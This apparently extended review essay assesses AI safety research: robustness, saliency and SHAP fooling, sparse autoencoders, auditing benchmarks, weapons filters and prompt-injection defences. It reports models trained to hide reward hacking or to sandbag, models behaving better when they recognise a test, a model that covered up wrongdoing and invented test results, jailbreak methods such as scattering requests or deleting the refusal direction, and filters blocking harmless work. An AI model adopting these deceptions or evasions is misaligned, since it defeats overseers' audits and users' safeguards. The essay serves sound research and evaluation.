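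In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) propose dividing the problem into parts that researchers can measure. Some robustness benchmarks count both copied text and dangerous instructions as failures. If a developer never trained its model to avoid copying, the model will do badly on that part even without an attack, and its total score will understate its robustness. Schwinn and colleagues would test each kind of harm separately, on models that other researchers can download, with shared rules and public rankings.

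Well-defined subproblems would make results easier to trust, but research on small changes to images already had a precise measure, shared rules and public rankings, and researchers improved on the measure without protecting against much else. Rando and colleagues, who recommend such subproblems, partly avoid this difficulty by asking researchers to state whether each paper is meant to fix a real vulnerability or to improve scientific understanding. A narrow test is reasonable for improving understanding, but it becomes misleading when researchers present the result as protection.

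### Designing systems that don't need robust models

Companies may be able to avoid many of these difficulties by changing the system around the model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies have no immediate need for robust models, and they support this with a simple calculation. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that come from attackers, and $z$ the accuracy that a company gives up by making the model robust. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model makes no more errors on attacks than on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The error rates are then

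$$\text{ordinary: } (1-p)(1-A) + p \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } 1 - A + z$$

If every attack fools the ordinary model, the ordinary and robust models are equally accurate overall when $z = Ap$, where $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy without attacks, $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ is how far the robust model's overall accuracy falls below $A$. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. Many robust models lose much more than one percentage point of accuracy, and training them can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power. Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a similar comparison for one image defence, which was worth using only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs.

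The answer changes if successful attacks do more damage than ordinary errors. When an attack costs $r$ times as much, the break-even loss of accuracy becomes

$$z = \frac{rpA}{1 - p + rp}$$

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a company could give up about 9 percentage points of accuracy for robustness if a successful attack cost ten times as much as an ordinary error, and about 48 points if it cost a hundred times as much. For a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, almost any loss of accuracy would be worth it, provided the robust model stopped the attacks. That is a generous assumption, because published defences have often failed.

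Raff and colleagues acknowledge that costs can differ this much, but think companies can often make attacks rarer or less useful instead. They suggest requiring a credit card to use a model, retraining it regularly so old attacks stop working, and having people check a random sample of its decisions. In other cases the attacker has an easier route. Someone who can secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could probably alter the patient's record instead.

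They reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks and concluded that robust models were most useful after a data breach, when attackers may know everything about the model, and when customers run the software themselves and can study it, as with antivirus programs. By this reasoning, language models that anyone can download are strong candidates for robust training, but they are also the models that attackers can most easily retrain.

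## Experiments on explanation methods and mechanistic interpretability

Checking an explanation is harder than checking whether an attack fooled a classifier, because nobody has a list of the true reasons for a network's decisions. Some researchers therefore change a model in a way that ought to change its explanations, and check whether they do. Others plant something in a model, such as a bias or a secret objective, and test whether an explanation method reveals it.

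### Saliency maps of networks that have learned nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. The researchers took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, drawing a new map after each step. If a map still looked the same once all the weights were random, it couldn't have been showing what the network had learned. Justin Gilmer and his co-author Ian Goodfellow also worked on that year's critique of research on small image changes.

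In another test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess the labels of new pictures, so its saliency maps should have differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The simplest maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the output, passed both tests. GradCAM, which does a similar calculation at a later layer, also passed. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that drops negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

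Some explanation methods multiply each pixel's value by its influence on the output. When several of the network's layers were randomized, the maps from these methods changed a lot numerically, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture. The bird stayed visible because the multiplication carries the image itself into the map. In a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the network does, and the digit stands out. Someone judging by eye could easily accept such a map as a sensible explanation of a network that had learned nothing useful.

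*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result of the 2018 test depends on the pictures used. If a picture contains only one object, a good map of a trained network and a poor map of a random network may both highlight it. The study used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. So failing the 2018 test doesn't prove that a method is useless. Neither study tested whether a map helps anyone prevent harm, so passing doesn't prove much either.

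### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built biased models that were designed to look fair. They imagined a company, such as a lender, that wants to use a discriminatory model but has to let regulators query it. LIME and SHAP both rely on altering the applicant's details. Many of the altered applicants are unrealistic, for example a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and an ordinary classifier can learn to tell them from real ones. The lender can use that classifier as a switch:

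$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real applicant} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the biased model, $\psi$ is a harmless one, and $e$ is what the regulator can query. Real applicants get the biased model's decisions, while the explanation method mostly receives the harmless model's outputs.

One of Slack and colleagues' datasets described 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased model decided purely by gender, and the harmless one by the size of the repayments relative to income. Another dataset covered 6,172 defendants in Florida, and the biased model predicted reoffending purely from race. Slack and colleagues reported that LIME and SHAP did not flag gender or race as important in any of the test cases.

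This is good evidence against relying on these methods to catch a dishonest lender, but weaker evidence about an honest one, who has no reason to build the switch. A regulator could also have caught this model more easily with a simple table of its real decisions. If the model decides by gender alone, the table would show every man getting one answer and every woman the other. An explanation method is only worth using if it finds things that simpler checks miss, and later researchers tested explanation methods against such checks.

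### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Sam Marks trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some of the teams had used interpretability tools productively.

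Four teams are too few to show how much those tools contributed, especially since the teams also had other methods. Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was a good baseline in the game. He took this as a sign that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he and others had realised.

However, Sheshadri and colleagues mention a later game in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those deliberately underperforming on tests.

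### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on whether the features that autoencoders extract were useful for the practical task of detecting harmful user requests from a chat model's activations, even when a jailbreak disguised them.

The baseline was a linear probe, which learns one weight for each activation in a layer and sums the weighted activations. The team compared it with probes limited to one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They expected the limited probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with few features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

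The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. The test set included jailbreaks absent from the training set and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
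| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training data | Much worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent.

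The features did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. A probe could have learned this difference instead of harmfulness. The team corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods can expose such flaws about as well. They saw no consistent advantage for autoencoders in their probing experiments either, although the two studies share some authors and so are not fully independent.

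Smith and colleagues decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They suspected that the field had invested too much in the method, though they didn't think it was useless.

Marks objected to the DeepMind team's interpretation, arguing that even an autoencoder that broke down the activations perfectly might not produce better probes, because a linear probe is already well suited to a concept that someone has labelled. Marks also doesn't count a probe as interpretability if researchers use it only to classify inputs. On that view, the experiment is evidence against interpretability in general, since a method that explains nothing did better. A member of the team replied that if autoencoders are justified on practical grounds, they should help with practical tasks such as detecting harmful intent.

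Another commenter thought the task was unfair because the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the dataset's, in which case an autoencoder that correctly found the model's concept would score lower. The commenter suggested testing whether the features predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data, for which the true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Researchers had often used that kind of reconstruction score to measure progress.

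### The auditing benchmarks of 2026

An auditing game with people is hard to repeat because the players remember the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human players with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

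Each behaviour had four versions. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them then received either weaker or stronger training against confessing.

The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses after each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, which is a generous standard.

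| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| The target model writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Control over the first words of the target's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

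Only the steering in the last row required access to the model's internals. It worsened the results because the steered models often produced false admissions of faults, and the agent wasted time on them.

White-box tools as a group raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points.

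In one case, the agent had to discover that a model was biased against AI regulation. It succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance. However, it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools and in 14 with activation oracles, which are models that describe another model's activations in words.

The agent was part of the problem. When a model had learned to fake solutions to programming problems, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A more capable agent might have made better use of this evidence.

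Other features of the design may favour white-box tools. Narrow training of this kind tends to leave traces that are easy to read in a model's activations, while a natural behaviour might be spread more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures how much a tool helps an agent predict a model's behaviour, also says it is unclear whether results on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. On the hardest models in AuditBench, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

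*Pando* (2026) separates two reasons why a white-box tool might seem to work. The tool may detect something inside the model, or the researchers may have asked better questions while using it. The benchmark therefore gives each white-box method and the black-box method it is compared with the same record of questions and answers. It also controls whether the model explains its decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all.

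When the explanations were true, reading them worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods helped, but most other white-box methods still failed. This is the best experimental support for looking inside models that might deceive people. However, gradient-based methods are closely related to saliency maps, which makes the result a little awkward for mechanistic interpretability, because its name was meant to set it apart from them.

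Some researchers have had more success removing a hidden objective than finding one. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes planting three harmless obsessions in each of two models, including one with an imaginary brand of dessert. When the researchers located matching features and suppressed them, the share of test answers that showed the obsession fell from 100% to zero. But they already knew what each obsession was and which prompts brought it out, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know.

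A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, trains one model to describe a target model's activations in English and another to reconstruct them from the description. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested these descriptions on auditing tasks, such as detecting when a model had made something up without saying so. Performance improved on every task early in training, but long training made it worse on some.

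The descriptions also contain many mistakes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) quotes another study's finding that nearly every description includes a claim that the surrounding text contradicts. That study concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in the claims they can't check, which are the ones an auditor would most want to use.

### Arguments about interpretability as safety work

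Barez and colleagues observe that many interpretability researchers assume understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. Even so, people took firm positions on it before most of these results were available.

Amodei argued that asking a model whether it is deceptive is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist, because the answer may tell you something but you can't rely on it. Looking inside the model might settle the matter, and might also let developers block all jailbreaks systematically instead of finding them one at a time. Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The results from *Pando* fit the part of his argument about dishonest models. The models in AuditBench also rarely confessed, but the best way of exposing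 them still didn't involve looking at their internals.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had predicted something like this in a forum post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He expected that if DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a language model, ordinary prompting would have contributed more than interpretability.

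Some of Segerie's other arguments don't depend on how well the tools work. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or just to one that can recognise guns. And a deceptive model may contain no deceptive thoughts to find. A cleaning robot in a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle, and a model that has never had the chance to seize power may have no plan for that, even if it would take the chance when it came. (Segerie took this example from Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher.)

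Richard Ngo strongly disagreed in a reply to Segerie, arguing that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that people can hardly imagine beforehand. That is true of science in general, but the same argument could defend almost any research programme, so it gives safety funders no particular reason to fund this one. A commenter on the DeepMind experiment argued more specifically that black-box methods may answer most questions about today's models and still fail on later ones.

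Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott objected to mechanistic interpretability as a whole in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers. They compared AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. They doubted that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a large model, whose weights take up terabytes, to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Any summary, they argued, would leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers are.

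Their list of failed methods is somewhat one-sided. They count saliency maps as a failure because guided backpropagation gave similar maps for trained and random networks, but two of the methods in the 2018 study passed the same test. The argument about compression is stronger, though it applies only to complete explanations. Marks, for example, never expected a complete explanation to be much more valuable than a rough one, and thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague interpretability should be useful already.

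Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using it look for patterns across many neurons and strengthen or weaken them. Closely related methods have had mixed results. Steering towards honesty was the worst tool in AuditBench, but steering also produced one of the clearest practical successes so far. Anthropic's existing tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model recognised that they were tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with this recognition, then subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

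*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now picks a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. In the paper's opening example, sparse autoencoders did no better than a single pair of prompts at suppressing a model's awareness of being tested. The team admits that it is hard to be sure such an intervention removes only that awareness and has no side effects. It also warns that researchers can get too good at the substitute task. For example, a lie detector that only detects a model thinking "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on that task and miss any real deception.

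*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* likewise proposes judging interpretability partly by what its explanations enable people to do. Critics think this standard will push out the research that makes the field distinctive. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), interpretability has drawbacks that black-box methods avoid, so when researchers compare the two on performance, only the work that raises the score survives, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. One commenter on DeepMind's essay pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that curiosity without a practical goal also drove much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers.

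The critics have a point if the aim is only to understand networks. But someone who asks for safety funding is claiming that their work helps prevent harm, and it is reasonable to ask for a test of that claim.

### Whether the task or the method sets safety work apart

The methods don't divide neatly into safety research and the rest. Language researchers were using linear probes years before anyone used one to detect jailbreaks, and sparse autoencoders came from signal processing. The traffic goes the other way too. One of Marks's own tests of interpretability for overseeing AI was a standard fairness problem: stopping a classifier that guesses people's occupations from relying on their gender, without any data labelled by gender. (Simply deleting gendered words also worked well.)

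The task is a better guide, though not a perfect one. Slack and colleagues gave investigators much the same problem as Anthropic's auditors did, a model that behaves badly and has been set up to hide it. But Slack and colleagues were concerned about unfair decisions, while Anthropic's auditors were concerned about a misaligned AI. Both projects are safety research under the aim criterion, and only the severity criterion separates them.

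Google DeepMind's team in effect classifies research by its task. It says that its new programme is not really mechanistic interpretability and that the label doesn't matter. By the same reasoning, an audit that uses only prompts could be safety research, while even an elegant explanation of how a network does arithmetic might not be.

Hendrycks seems to have based the decision on expected results instead. In a comment on the same essay, the person responsible for leaving interpretability out of the 2021 agenda "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" said they did so because they were sceptical of the mechanistic approach. The objection was to the method rather than the tasks, since the agenda still included finding trojans and explaining unusual behaviour to operators.

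### Whether understanding models also speeds up capabilities

Interpretability could meet the aim criterion but fail the differential one if it helped people build more capable models. According to Segerie, the discovery of induction heads, the components that continue a repeated pattern, led to better network designs. Segerie's other example is the logit lens, a technique for reading off a model's top-ranked word at an intermediate layer. If the prediction is already clear by then, the model can skip the remaining layers and answer faster.

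These examples are weak evidence. Segerie doesn't estimate how much either one sped up progress, and the paper on faster answers uses a method very similar to the logit lens but doesn't cite it, so its authors may have had the idea independently. Neither example is a controlled comparison like those researchers have made of auditing tools.

Segerie's general argument is more persuasive. Safety is harder to measure than speed or accuracy, so an engineer with a new insight into a model will usually find it easier to make the model faster than safer. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that if a short explanation could capture a huge model's behaviour, developers could probably make the model far smaller and more efficient. The most ambitious kind of interpretability would therefore bring the largest gains in capabilities, if it worked. Partial tools carry less of this risk, but they can still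 help attackers. For example, researchers found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations. They confirmed this by removing that direction, which jailbreaks the model.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability in industries where customers need explanations. He mentioned mortgage decisions, which the law requires lenders to be able to explain. Interpretability would let companies use AI in more places without making the models more capable. This commercial demand also weakens the claim that only people concerned about safety would pay for the research.

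There is some evidence both for and against the usefulness of the logit lens. In AuditBench, it gave the agent little help with any type of model, but a closely related method made language models faster.

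## What AI companies use the two kinds of work for

AI companies use adversarial defences and interpretability tools in their work on commercial models, although in experiments attackers broke most defences and interpretability tools seldom beat simpler methods. Most of the public evidence comes from system cards, the documents that companies publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards, and companies choose what to include in them. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on both subjects, but its practice may not be typical of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

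### Filters that protect the public

Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) that its September model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company offers the model to the general public as Claude Fable 5.1, with filters that block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, and to vetted people and organisations as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser filters.

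Anthropic's weapons filters are classifiers trained on artificial examples, using a written list of rules (a "constitution") about what to block. The original design, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one filter for requests and another for answers. This design refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased the computing the model needed by 23%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in that design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material, or get the model to disguise its answer to look harmless to a filter that couldn't see the question. These tricks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. But the gap between those two figures suggests that a better attack might reduce accuracy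 less.

The team therefore built a filter that reads each answer together with the request, and then looked for ways to reduce the computation it needed. One was to have a small filter check everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe on the model's own activations. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. On one mid-sized model, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

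In the table, a break is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. Computing costs are relative to the first row.

| Design | Computing cost | Breaks | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
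| Probe, then probe and filter combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the first design still added about 23% to the model's computing, the last would add less than 1%. The gain in robustness is less certain than this reduction in computing. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 breaks in 993,000 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement, although the questions and the payments to testers changed between rounds.

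Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38%. But a filter of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests by their own figures, so most of the drop came from something other than the new design.

In over 1,700 hours of trying, no tester found a jailbreak that got the final version to answer all eight questions in detail. Testers in the paid programme found no such jailbreak for the third design either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. These tests don't show how many real attacks the filters have prevented, because that depends on what the blocked users would otherwise have done.

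OpenAI also checks biology requests in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first filter only detects whether a conversation is about biology, while Anthropic's first filter screens for attempted jailbreaks.

The filters also affect ordinary users. Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, comparing them isolates the effect of the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points to a 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench, which the cybersecurity filter caused on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A month earlier, Anthropic had cut the biology blocks on the previous model, Fable 5, by about 85% because they were stopping too much harmless work, but it kept the blocks on virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The filters meet the differential criterion more plainly than most projects do, since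 they block some harm and make the product slightly worse.

### Defences that protect the customer

A weapons filter protects people who may never use the model, while defences against prompt injection mainly protect the customer. Anthropic defends against prompt injection with detectors that inspect the material an agent reads before it acts and, in some products, a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

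The measured success of these defences depends heavily on the attacker. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1.

| Test | Without the extra defences | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks from public contests | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Coding, attacker trained on the test scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger version of that attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
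| Controlling a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Using a web browser | 2.64% | 0% (both layers) |

On the fixed attacks, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company. The strongest coding attacker still got through at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios, even with the detectors on. Anthropic considers that attacker unrealistically powerful, because it practised on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. The browser result probably understates the risk, because testers had developed those attacks against an older model.

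The two kinds of protection can also interfere with each other. When the cybersecurity filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was among them, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would resist every attack. But if it would have resisted the ones that succeeded against Opus 4.8, a filter meant to protect the public made the customer's agent easier to hijack.

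Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, criticised how Anthropic reported on the previous model. According to their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection, and Anthropic disclosed this quietly under a reassuring headline. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Both companies had published the unfavourable numbers, so the complaint is about emphasis. Outsiders can't check for results that a company leaves out.

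### Looking inside a model before its release

Anthropic first used mechanistic interpretability in a pre-release assessment in 2025, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. This made its good results on ordinary tests less reassuring, but Anthropic released the model.

In 2026 the company began using these tools during training as well. *Section 4b*, part of a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes an automated system that monitored the model's sparse-autoencoder features linked to deception, reward hacking and distress, and picked out transcripts in which they were unusually active. Another part, *White-Box Interpretability*, describes two episodes in which earlier versions of the model covered up wrongdoing while features linked to concealment were active. In one, the model called its own trick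 "sneaky", so a person reading the transcript would also have had good reason to be suspicious.

For the September 2026 model, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activations. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts that ordinary monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, and looked for places where the descriptions differed from or went beyond what the model had written. Anthropic lists ten patterns found this way.

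In one transcript, the model claimed to have tested two versions of a computer game's opponent, although it had no way of running code. People could tell the claim was false without interpretability, but the descriptions suggested that the model was inventing the results, which is some evidence that it was not simply confused. In another transcript, the model handled a long conversation with an emotionally dependent user well, while the descriptions suggested that it was treating the exchange as a graded exercise. In the most interesting pattern, which is harder to find by reading transcripts, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the descriptions suggested that it had already decided to. Such descriptions often contain errors, so an auditor would want to confirm this another way.

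Anthropic concluded that none of the ten patterns indicated significant misalignment, and it released the model. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of what models had done in cybersecurity tests, not because of evidence about their internals. Outside evaluators had caught those incidents, but Anthropic's own evaluations had not.

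Interpretability may still have influenced the decision by finding nothing worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons for thinking that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One is the alignment assessment, which combines interpretability with behavioural tests and a review of the training data, so it is hard to tell how much the interpretability evidence contributed. The reviewer Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic gathers a lot of data for its risk categories and then decides by "vibes", although he thinks most of its decisions are good. If he is right, an outsider can't know what interpretability result would have stopped a release.

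### Uses in products

The linear probe in the weapons filter does much more routine work than any audit. In a trial from December 2025 to January 2026, it screened real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passed about 5.5% of them to the second stage. It made different mistakes from the separate filters, so combining it with one of them worked better than combining two separate filters. By Marks's standard, the probe is a robustness tool rather than interpretability, even though it reads activations, because nobody has to understand the model for it to work.

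Steering has had a more controversial use. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it would make the model less helpful for developing frontier AI, using methods that included steering its activations, and would not show users when this happened. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours after an angry reaction, and now visibly switches such users to an older model. Weakening the model this way could slow dangerous research, but it could also hold back competitors.

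Lenders are legally required to explain their decisions, which supports a market for explainability tools but gives an AI company little reason to search its own models for hidden objectives. A bank can use a decision tree or SHAP without any research on language models, and neither the bank nor its regulator has to worry about catastrophe to want those explanations.

### What companies would do anyway

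In 2024, Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives that AI companies might have to do each kind of safety research: reputation, regulation and usefulness. They deliberately left out the values of staff and leaders, so their analysis is a reasonable way to apply the counterfactual criterion, which excludes work that ordinary motives would have produced anyway.

They found that companies had strong incentives to work on robustness. Microsoft's reputation had suffered when its Bing chatbot threatened users, and they expected more robust systems to be usable where mistakes have serious consequences. They also thought regulators might demand proof of robustness for surgical robots, driverless cars and military systems. Their overall judgement has held up well, though much of the commercial pressure now comes from AI agents. An assistant that reads a customer's email is hard to sell if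 any stranger can give it orders. Companies would almost certainly work on prompt injection without a safety community, so this work is ordinary product security by the counterfactual criterion.

Weapons filters are a harder case, because customers gain little from them and lose some performance. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its safeguards allow it to offer the model to all users. The filter opens up that market only because Anthropic is unwilling to release such a model without one, so the apparent commercial motive depends on the company's own policy. A company with no such policy, and no fear of lawsuits or regulators, could release the model unfiltered and save the expense.

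Without its safety researchers, a company might still build a filter because of its own policies and the law. Anthropic, for example, now has a formal framework for complying with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. If the concern behind those policies and laws had never existed either, the filter probably wouldn't exist. Cunningham and colleagues' work on making the filter 40 times cheaper is different, because any company that has to run a filter would pay for that improvement.

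Delaney and colleagues found weaker and less direct incentives for mechanistic interpretability. Customers would hardly notice progress, although it might attract technical staff, and a better understanding of models might eventually help companies improve them. Anthropic had written most of the papers, which Delaney and colleagues thought might reflect the company's particular history and values. They also expected rules on explainable decisions to require significant advances in interpretability, and noted that companies might fear progress because it could bring such rules forward. The EU's rules have not matched that expectation so far, as Article 13 of the AI Act doesn't require anyone to explain a model's internal computations. Pre-release audits of a model's internals still look like work that few companies would do for profit, whereas probes that need little compute have an obvious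 commercial use.

Outside research can also change companies' incentives. Delaney and colleagues found no papers from the three companies on controlling models that may be untrustworthy, and predicted that the companies would take up the subject if outsiders showed it was promising. By September 2026 Anthropic was testing its models' ability to evade monitoring in an adapted version of LinuxArena, which Redwood Research had developed with EquiStamp. Two years earlier, such tests would clearly have counted as safety research under the counterfactual criterion, but their classification is less clear now that a leading company runs them before a release.
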